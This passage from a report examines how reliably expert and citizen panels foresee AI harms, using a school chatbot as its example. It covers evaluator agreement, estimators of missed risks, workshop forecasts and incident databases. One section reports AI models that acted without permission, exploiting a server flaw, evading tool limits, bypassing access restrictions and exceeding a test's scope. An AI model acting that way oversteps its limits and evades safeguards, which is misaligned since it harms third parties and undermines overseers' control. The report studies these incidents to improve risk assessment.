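Usability research has tested this kind of disagreement more often than any other field mentioned here. Usability evaluators inspect a product, or watch people use it, and list the problems. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one. The recordings were identical, so the differences came from the evaluators. Experience does not seem to remove these differences. In *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen had nine experienced professionals watch one set of moderated sessions. On average, each reported 33% of the problems that the nine found together.

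*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies of three common usability evaluation methods. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novices and experts disagreed, and they did so about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

In a larger collection of usability studies, evaluators who saw the same evidence agreed much more than those who did not, but still far from completely. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* lists 33 agreement figures, from 4% to 75%, with a median of 27%. Where the evaluators had not all watched the same people use the product, the median in Sauro's table is 17%, and MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* also gives about 17% for studies with few controls. Where they had all watched the same people, Sauro reports a median of 59% from nine figures, but the table marks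 ten, and their median is about 50%, which is still well above 17%.

The district can apply this by giving every panel the same description of the chatbot, with the same screenshots and the same assumptions about safeguards. Hertzum and Jacobsen also blame vague goals, which lead evaluators to test different tasks, vague procedures, which leave them anchored on their first ideas, and vague criteria, which let anything count as a problem. All three faults are possible in a values workshop, and a written script and a definition of harm should reduce them. No study here varied only the facilitator, so the size of the facilitator's effect is unknown. It could be large, because a facilitator who cuts the silent writing short may lose many ideas.

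The percentages from usability studies don't carry over well to workshops. Usability evaluators often worked alone, whereas a panel pools the ideas of ten people, so two panels might agree more than two evaluators would. But they might also agree less, because evaluators can watch someone struggle to find a button, while panelists have to imagine future harms, such as a child losing autonomy in 2028. Coders have an easier task than either group when they list harms, because each note already describes one. Their task is most like the evaluators' when they have to decide which value is at stake.

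Measured agreement depends on who decides whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the problems they had found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems separately. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and its overall level was similar whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching, but the three groups disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that nobody should assume there is one correct matching.

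The school's notes raise the same difficulty. "Father reads chats" and "parents get a weekly summary" could be one risk or two. It is sensible to match two notes only if the same remedy would deal with both, and to have two people do the matching without knowing which panel wrote which note. The district should report its results under both a strict and a loose rule, because the choice of rule has an even larger effect on the estimates below.

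### Estimating what two groups missed

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a pond can catch 40, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 30 and 15 have marks, then half of the second catch was marked. The 40 marked fish are therefore probably about half of the fish in the pond, which makes 80. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for risks, with two panels in place of the two catches:

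estimated total = (risks found by panel A × risks found by panel B) / risks found by both

Suppose panel A finds 40 risks and panel B finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 15 = 80. Together the panels found 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 different risks, so they missed about 25.

Now suppose the coders match more loosely and count 20 risks as shared. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The panels now have 50 different risks between them, so the estimate of what they missed falls from 25 to 10. It falls only because the coders decided that five more pairs of notes describe the same risk.

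The estimate is also uncertain because the number of shared risks depends partly on chance. With 15 shared risks, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 58 to 99 for the total, so the panels could have missed anywhere from 3 to 44. For the two hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures, of which they had found 83. They may therefore have missed more than 60, even though each team had experienced staff and spent six hours on a familiar process.

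The formula relies on several assumptions:

- Both panels are looking for the same risks, so they need the same description of the system and the same definition of harm.
- The coders have matched the risks correctly.
- Neither panel has influenced the other. A facilitator who mentions an idea from the first session to the second panel creates overlap that means nothing.
- Each risk is equally easy to find, or at least the risks that one panel finds easily are no easier than others for the other panel.

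The last assumption is almost always false, because some harms, such as cheating, are much easier to think of than others. Suppose the chatbot has 120 risks, and a panel has a 70% chance of naming each of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of naming each of the 70 obscure ones. On average, each panel names 35 obvious risks and 7 obscure ones, or 42 in all. The two panels share about 25, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 70, when the true number is 120.

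Similar training makes this worse. If both panels consist mainly of lawyers and engineers, both will tend to name leaked records and overlook a girl who is ashamed to ask for help. Their lists will overlap heavily, so the formula will give a low estimate of how many risks are missing. Shared prompts have the same effect. If both panels draw the card combination about a parent in a custody dispute, or get hints from the same language model, the resulting notes should not count towards the overlap.

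The estimate can also be too high. A panel of pupils and a panel of vendors' engineers might find 40 and 30 risks but share only 5, which would give an estimate of 240. That number reflects how differently the two groups think more than how many risks exist. The organisers should therefore use panels recruited in the same way and treat the result as a minimum. Even then, the estimate covers only risks that people like these might think of in answer to these questions, and it includes far-fetched ones.

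### An estimate from a single group

A district with only one panel can still make an estimate, provided that participants wrote their notes separately. The method treats each person's notes as a separate sample. Suppose ten people name 55 different harms, of which 24 appear in only one person's notes, 12 in exactly two people's, and 19 in three or more.

A harm that one person in ten thought of came close to being missed. If there are many such harms and few that two people named, there are probably others that nobody named. The Chao2 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao developed for problems such as counting species, turns this reasoning into a formula:

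estimated minimum = harms found + ((n − 1) / n) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

Here n is the number of people, Q₁ is the number of harms that only one person named, and Q₂ is the number that exactly two people named. For this panel, the estimate is 55 + 0.9 × 24² / (2 × 12) = 55 + 21.6, or about 77. The panel has therefore missed at least about 22 harms.

Chao2 gives a minimum because, on average, it equals the true total if every harm is equally easy to think of and falls below it if some are harder than others. A single estimate can still be too high by chance.

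The estimate also depends heavily on which harms the coder treats as the same. Suppose a second coder decides that eight of the 24 harms that only one person named are four harms, each described by two people in different words. The panel now has 51 harms, with 16 named by one person and 16 by two. The estimated total drops to 51 + 0.9 × 16² / (2 × 16), or about 58, and the estimated number missed drops by two thirds, from 22 to 7.

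The count should include only the notes about harms that people wrote silently before the break. Once people have read the notes on the wall, they either leave out harms that others have already written about, which makes those harms look rarer than they are, or write variations on them. The coders should also count people rather than notes. Nobody can make this calculation for the Washington session because there is no record of who wrote each note.

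### Pooling the lists and deciding how many groups to run

Low overlap is not necessarily a fault. Sauro argues that the goal of usability testing is a better product, not agreement, and that several evaluators with different perspectives will catch more problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen also recommend using more than one evaluator, because nobody can eliminate the disagreement completely. On this view, a second panel is useful when it finds risks that the first panel missed.

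In the hospital study, for example, a consultant who had not taken part read Team A's list after the meetings and objected that it left out the timing of doses and blood samples. In the consultant's experience, this was the most common failing. Team B's top five included a closely related failure, that staff did not record when they took the blood, which makes the test result unreliable. Anyone comparing the two lists would have noticed the omission from Team A's.

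The STRIDE study also gives some support to pooling. In the two categories with the most omissions, Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept missing. If different teams miss different threats, pooling their results can recover some of what each team missed.

This reply is convincing if the district wants to find as many possible harms as it can, but less so if it wants to know which harms matter most. Combining the two hospital lists would still leave the hospital with two incompatible sets of scores and two top fives with nothing in common. Pooling doesn't help much with comparing products either. If one panel finds 30 risks in one vendor's chatbot and another panel finds 45 in a competitor's, the difference may come entirely from the panels. To compare products, the district should have the same panels examine both, with half the panels starting with each product.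 To rank the risks, it should combine the lists first, then ask both panels to judge every item privately.

Pooling results also brings in more mistakes. Each STRIDE team reported about five wrong threats. Because there are only so many correct threats, later teams increasingly repeat those already found, but they can always add new mistakes. The share of mistakes in the combined list may therefore grow as more teams contribute, and somebody has to remove them.

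The gains from extra groups shrink quickly. If each group independently has the same chance p of finding any given risk, k groups together find a share of the risks equal to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The middle column below uses the STRIDE teams' average of 36% for p. The last column uses the example with 50 obvious and 70 obscure risks, where a single group finds almost the same share.

| Number of groups | All risks equally easy to find | Some obvious, most obscure |
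|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 35% |
| 2 | 59% | 49% |
| 3 | 74% | 56% |
| 4 | 83% | 61% |
| 5 | 89% | 65% |

The last column is probably more accurate for a values workshop. By the third group, most of the obvious risks have been listed, and each new group adds only a few obscure ones. At that point, it makes more sense to change the kind of people or the questions than to recruit ten more people like the first ten. The district does this with its parents' and pupils' sessions.

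Two similar panels are a sensible minimum for a decision that is hard to reverse, because comparing their lists shows how much the results depend on who took part. A second panel of ten would take about twenty hours of the participants' time, plus the coding. Whether to run a third should depend on which risks the second adds, not how many. Even one new harm that would change the contract makes it worth asking ten more people, but the official can stop if the second panel adds fifteen notes that are mostly variations on cheating.

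## Whether the imagined risks turn out to be real

Two panels can list the same risk and both be wrong about it. A false alarm is a listed harm that never happens, or that happens but doesn't matter, and a miss is a harm that matters but isn't listed. False alarms cost the district money and may deprive its pupils of a useful tutor, whereas after a miss a child may be the first to discover the harm. Organisers who ask for as many ideas as possible, as the Washington team did, accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

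Workshop notes don't show how common false alarms and missed harms are. Counting false alarms requires finding out what happened after the workshop, and counting misses requires a list of harms from a source other than the panel. Estimates based on the overlap between panels can't replace that list, because they cover only harms that similar people might have thought of. The evidence has to come from the people affected, later events or incident records.

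### Asking the people affected

Owens and colleagues tested their panel's ideas on users of voice assistants. Their two rounds of brainstorming had produced six properties of speech that a designer could exploit. For each property, they chose a pair of short scenarios, one they considered deceptive and one they didn't. They copied four of the six deceptive scenarios from things they had seen real devices do and made up the other two.

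In May 2022, 93 Americans with smart speakers took an online survey. Each person got three of the twelve scenarios at random. For each scenario, they read the user's lines aloud, played a recording of the assistant's reply, and rated the exchange on a five-point scale from "very unproblematic" to "very problematic". Between 20 and 25 people rated each scenario. The percentages below combine the top two ratings.

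| Property of voice interfaces | Deceptive version | Problematic | Other version | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service also has a website or app | Sends a user who wants to cancel to the website | 39% | Cancels after one question | 0% |
| Users can't see their options | Suggests new apps when asked which ones are installed | 71% | Lists the installed apps | 8% |
| Sound fills the room | Plays an unexplained sound, so that the user asks about it and hears about notifications | 8% | Mentions notifications after telling the time | 5% |
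| It is hard to tell which company's software is speaking | Opens a different app with a similar name | 35% | Opens the right app | 9% |
| Users have to hear things in order | Promotes its own weather service before it will open another app | 52% | Opens the app | 0% |
| Volume and tone can vary | States the benefits of membership loudly and the words for cancelling quietly | 38% | States both at the same volume | 25% |

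Overall, participants rated the deceptive scenarios as problematic 41% of the time and unproblematic 44% of the time. For the other scenarios, the figures were 8% and 85%. Deception also made a large difference in a statistical model (p < 0.0001). The paper attributes the 140 ratings of deceptive scenarios to 45 participants, which can't be right, because 45 people with three scenarios each could have given at most 135.

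The panel was therefore right about the direction, but its success varied from pair to pair. Participants strongly objected to an assistant that wouldn't list their apps. They hardly distinguished between the two notification scenarios, as only two people rated the first as problematic and only one rated the second. In the volume pair, a quarter objected even to the version without the trick, apparently because they disliked any sales pitch while trying to cancel.

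Whether the 44% counts against the experts depends on why those people saw no problem. Some didn't notice the trick, such as a participant who got the wrong app and called it "a typical interaction with a smart device". Others noticed but didn't mind, including one who compared the quiet cancellation message to having "an employee of the company in your house" but thought this was normal for subscriptions. Others found the assistant helpful, or didn't seem to realise that a company could have designed it differently.

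The people who didn't notice a trick are evidence for the experts, since a trick works best on someone who overlooks it. Owens and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users failed to spot deceptive designs on screens, and experiments in which such designs changed what people chose. But experts can't explain away every answer like this. If they count both objections and the lack of objections as confirmation that a design is manipulative, no survey could show that they were wrong. Participants had heard the notification sound and knew what it was for, and three quarters of them rated the exchange as unproblematic. That is fair evidence that the panel overestimated the risk of this trick, at least for the speaker's owner. Guests in the same room might feel differently, but the survey didn't include them.

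A better test would measure what people do. Researchers could give the quiet message to half of a group who want to cancel, and check a week later how many in each half still have the subscription. They could then explain the trick and ask people if they mind. If more of those who got the message stay subscribed, and they resent the trick, the experts were right even though nobody complained at first. Researchers should also show people both versions. Participants saw three scenarios drawn at random from twelve, so about 73% would have seen no matching pair and had little to compare the deceptive version with.

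The survey also included a small check for anything the original list had missed. Of the 93 participants, 22 said a voice assistant had tried to trick them, and Owens and colleagues found no new property or type of trick in their accounts. But the researchers who wrote the original list also decided what counted as new, and people can't report tricks they never noticed.

### A 2019 workshop on AI and crime

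Users can judge a design that already exists, but a prediction has to wait for events. In February 2019, researchers at University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on crimes that AI might make possible over the next fifteen years. The 31 guests were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and government, and 7 from companies. The organisers had collected examples from research, news and fiction, and briefed the guests on them before each session. Groups of four to six then rated these crimes, along with any that they added themselves, on four dimensions:

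- harm to victims or society
- criminal profit, meaning how far the crime would achieve its aim, whether that was money, terror or damage to someone's reputation
- achievability, or how feasible the crime would be
- defeatability, on which a high score meant that the crime would be hard to stop

For each dimension, a group placed its sticky notes on a grid with seven columns, which held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes. The shape made groups pick out the extremes and spared them from putting the middle in exact order. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the six groups' scores, put the four dimensions on a common scale and combined them:

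severity = the smaller of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad it would be. The ranking uses the smaller of the two sums, so a crime needs both a good chance of success and serious consequences to reach the top. Suppose one crime scores 2.5 on the first sum and 0 on the second, while another scores 1.0 and 1.2. The first has the higher total, but the second ranks higher, by 1.0 to 0.

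The organisers give the number of crimes as 18 but describe 20, and *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020) also gives 20. The six ranked as most worrying were fake audio and video of real people, driverless vehicles as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, attacks on systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. The bottom six were the exploitation of biased algorithms, small burglar robots that get in through letterboxes or cat flaps, tricks for evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking and, in last place, forged art or music.

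The predictions about fake audio and video and about phishing have held up well. CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), from a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, reports that AI-enabled crime is accelerating substantially, most visibly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. UNICRI's *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, describes phishing messages that mention a victim's online history, and impersonations that criminals can make from a handful of social media photos. The UCL guests' forecast looks weaker in one detail, that criminals who impersonate people for money would find individuals easier targets than institutions. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about £20 million after a video call with fake versions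 of colleagues.

Other predictions are harder to judge. There seems to be no public record of terrorists using a driverless car as a weapon, although such cars now carry passengers in several cities. That looks like a false alarm so far, but the fifteen-year forecast period runs until 2034. The workshop placed cyberattacks that learn as they go only in the middle group, partly because the guests weren't sure they were feasible. UNICRI reports that over the last two years AI has helped criminals automate malware development and the attacks themselves, so the workshop probably rated this threat too low.

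Among the lowest-rated risks, burglar robots have yet to become a recognisable problem. The guests dismissed forgery partly because AI could do little more than copy the broad style of famous painters in digital images. Image and music generators have made that reason obsolete, though fooling an auction house still requires a physical painting. The low rating for stalking can't be checked against events or crime figures, because it rests on a judgement about what matters. The organisers explain that stalking was rated low because it harms one person at a time, not because they doubted how damaging it is.

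The clearest miss is AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. CETaS includes them among the areas where the growth of AI-enabled crime is most evident, and *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a March 2025 workshop on actual cases, mentions cases with thousands of criminal images. None of the 20 crimes on the UCL list covers such images, although they are plainly criminal and one of the UCL sessions was about fake content. The guests' preference for threats to society as a whole may explain the omission.

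The successes are also less impressive than they seem, because faked videos and phishing both existed in 2019 and the organisers had taken many of their examples from the news. Someone who had only read the same articles might have named most of the same crimes. The workshop's list would have to do better than one made from the news alone to show that the workshop added anything.

### The replica and companion scenarios since 2023

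In the Washington team's MemoryMate scenarios, Riley becomes obsessed with a chatbot that imitates a former partner, Alex. The scenarios closely resemble a real case. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. She alleged that her son had become dependent on a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, withdrawn from other people and killed himself.

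This case matches the scenario's central chain of events, from attachment to withdrawal to self-harm, but the person harmed was a child and the chatbot imitated a fictional character. The case has no equivalent of the scenario's other victim, the former partner whom the chatbot imitates without permission.

The legal forecast has also done fairly well. The Washington team rated a product liability claim over MemoryMate as a "maybe". In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge let most of the mother's claims proceed, including product liability. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the chatbot caused the death, so "maybe" is still about right.

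New laws have changed the answers more than court rulings have. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people injured by a violation sue. If Riley lived in California, there might now be a claim that did not exist in 2023. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It would probably not help Alex in MemoryMate+, because Riley uses the sexual replica in private and publishes nothing.

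As with the crime workshop, part of this forecast was already in the news. The 2023 paper discusses a man who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, so the team knew this kind of harm was possible. The scenario added a product, a sequence of steps and a family with a legal problem. These details make it more useful to a lawyer than the news story, but the scenario didn't predict anything new.

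### Comparing the lists with incident records

A researcher can look for harms that an earlier list missed by starting with harms that have happened and counting how many the list included. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three widely used collections of publicly reported cases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and AIAAIC, which covers AI controversies as well as incidents.

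*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison on a larger scale, using 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. It compares these cases with risks that developers described on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and with risks that researchers listed in the same MIT repository that supplied the Delphi study's categories. The table shows the share of each source in five of the paper's seven categories.

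| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories (discrimination or toxic content, and failures of the system itself) make up 81% of the developers' risks and 51% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts overlook malicious use and misinformation. They don't consider the researchers' emphasis on social harms and overreliance a mistake, because these harms develop slowly and are less likely to make the news.

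The evidence for a blind spot is stronger for developers than for researchers. Lists of risks describe kinds of harm, while incident databases count events, so a researcher who lists voice fraud once and six kinds of inequality has not predicted that inequality will be six times as common. Also, a language model, GPT-4o, sorted the incidents, while people sorted the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the researchers' risks, many of its errors involved putting risks under malicious use or misinformation when people had put them elsewhere. If it made the same errors with the incidents, that could explain part of the five-point gap for malicious use. The developers' percentages partly reflect which risk sections people copied most, because Rao and colleagues counted repeated text and 96% of the risk sections on the site were exact copies of others.

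Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared an expert ranking of risks with recorded incidents. OWASP is a volunteer organisation that publishes lists of the most important software security risks, and Lambros and Wilson both help lead its list for language models. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 risks by importance. Lambros and Wilson built a second ranking from 6,639 incidents in public databases, using three language models to classify the incidents and a statistical model to correct for classification errors.

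The two rankings barely agreed. Weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. These are the five largest disagreements.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) | 1 | 12 |
| Planting false information in a model's long-term memory | 4 | 16 |
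| Attacks through the tools that a model is connected to | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Criminals and others using a model as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson offer a plausible explanation for each. Developers actively defend against prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach the databases. The memory and tool attacks are too new for many cases to have been recorded. Many cases of misinformation and weaponised use involve deepfakes, which harm people without any security flaw in a language model, so security experts may not have thought these cases belonged on the list. The three models and human reviewers also had trouble telling misinformation and weaponised use apart.

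None of this shows that the experts were right. Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust", but their tests show only that other classifiers would have put the incidents in much the same order. The incident ranking isn't a reliable standard for judging the experts either. Prompt injection's true place in it could be anywhere from 4th to 18th, and Lambros and Wilson never measured how accurately the models classified news reports, which supplied many of the misinformation cases. The practitioners also scored importance rather than frequency, and the two can differ for good reasons.

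### A kind of harm that the early workshops lacked

Some recent incidents don't fit the early lists at all. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four things its Claude models did on real websites without permission. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a model sent a police department a homicide tip that began "I may have information regarding this case."

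Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but others were more serious. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

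None of the five Washington scenarios or the 20 UCL crimes involves a system doing something nobody asked it to do. The scope of each workshop partly explains the omission. UCL asked about crimes, so its guests looked for criminals. The Washington team asked about programs that generate text and images, and its session took place three weeks before OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT act through other companies' services. Still, AI safety researchers had been writing for years about systems that pursue a goal in ways their designers didn't intend, and a panelist from that field might well have raised the risk.

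The questions suggested earlier for the school have the same gap. They cover malicious, negligent and well-meaning people, so every harm the panel lists will start with something a person does. The district should add a fourth column for things the chatbot might do that nobody wanted, such as emailing a parent because it has inferred that a pupil is in danger. It should also repeat the round on harms if the vendor later lets the chatbot browse the web or send messages, because the panel will have considered a chatbot without those abilities.

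### Why hindsight misleads

Vague predictions are easy to confirm. A note that reads "privacy" would match hundreds of recorded incidents, whereas "father gets a password reset by phoning the school office" might match one or none. The second note is still far more useful to the school. Rao and colleagues found a developer who had listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". That could count as a prediction of deepfake fraud, fake dating profiles or political disinformation, but it would not have helped anyone prevent them. People who know what happened will also tend to read it into an old note.

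A good warning can look wrong later because people acted on it. If the district turns off the weekly summaries because of the panel's scenario, no father will learn a secret from one, and in two years the scenario may look like a false alarm. Prompt injection may rank low in the incident data for the same reason. The best check is to look at places that didn't act on the warning, such as other districts that bought the same chatbot and left the summaries on. This comparison is imperfect because districts that ignore warnings may differ in other ways too.

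A predicted harm that occurs but that nobody reports also looks like a false alarm. Incident databases mostly contain events that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on AI. A boy whose father confronts him about a private question is unlikely to tell the school, let alone a journalist, and no single news story will show that a generation of pupils has become worse at planning essays.

A company can miss incidents even when it holds all the records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.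 A school district that relies on complaints will know much less about what its chatbot has done.

### A scoring rule fixed in advance

Organisers can't remove these problems, but they can avoid choosing a flattering test afterwards by writing down before the launch what would count as success. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) takes a similar approach to tracking trends in harm, applying a fixed two-part question to a database of 1,405 incidents. An incident is a full match only if it meets both parts, and a partial match if there is too little information to judge one of them. The framework treats the resulting trend as a lower bound and measures how far raters agree.

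For the school, each scenario would become a claim with a place, a period and a threshold. "Privacy will suffer" would become "Within two years, at least one pupil in the district will get into trouble at home because of a weekly summary." The district would also fix the following in advance:

- **Evidence:** The counsellor's records, a yearly anonymous survey of pupils, and the school office's log of password resets.
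- **Match rule:** The same kind of person suffers the same kind of harm through the same feature of the chatbot. If only the broad value matches, it doesn't count.
- **Verdicts:** "Happened", "did not happen", "prevented" or "can't tell". "Prevented" requires a safeguard that was in place before the period began and that breaks a particular link in the scenario. "Did not happen" requires evidence that would probably have revealed the harm.
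- **Judges:** Two people who did not attend the workshop, who work separately and don't know which list a claim came from.

Panellists estimate the probability that each claim will come true, assuming the planned safeguards are in place. The Brier score measures how far each estimate was from the outcome. It is (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The following results for five claims are invented.

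| Claim for the first two years | Panel's estimate | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil gets into trouble at home because of a weekly summary | 20% | Happened | 0.64 |
| A pupil posts a classmate's chats | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| The vendor raises the price by more than a quarter | 30% | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| Teachers wrongly accuse five or more pupils who are new to English of cheating | 50% | Can't tell | Not scored |
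| A parent gets a pupil's password by ringing the office | 10% | Prevented | Not scored |

The panel's average over the three scored claims is 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time. If the counsellor had said 40% for the first claim and agreed with the others on the rest, the counsellor's average would be 0.20. The district should keep individual estimates because the panel's average can hide the person who understood the problem. It should also publish the number of unscored claims, because a panel has not passed the test if nearly all its claims end in "can't tell", even if it did well on the rest.

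The judges should separately count the serious incidents that the panel didn't foresee. Suppose the district records 24 serious incidents in two years and 15 of them match one of the panel's scenarios. The panel's coverage is 15/24, or 63%. That figure means little until the district compares it with the coverage of the list of harms that a language model wrote the day before the workshop. If the model's list matches 13 of the 24, the panel has added little overall, unless the incidents that only the panel foresaw were among the worst. The two lists should be the same length, since a longer list will match more incidents whatever its quality. The judges should also describe each of the nine incidents that the panel missed and decide whether it was outside the workshop's scope, which would call for a wider scope rather than a better panel.

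A dozen claims from one district are too few to show whether its panel was good or just lucky. Twenty districts using the same form would have 240 claims between them, and districts that turned the summaries off could compare their pupils with pupils in districts that left them on.
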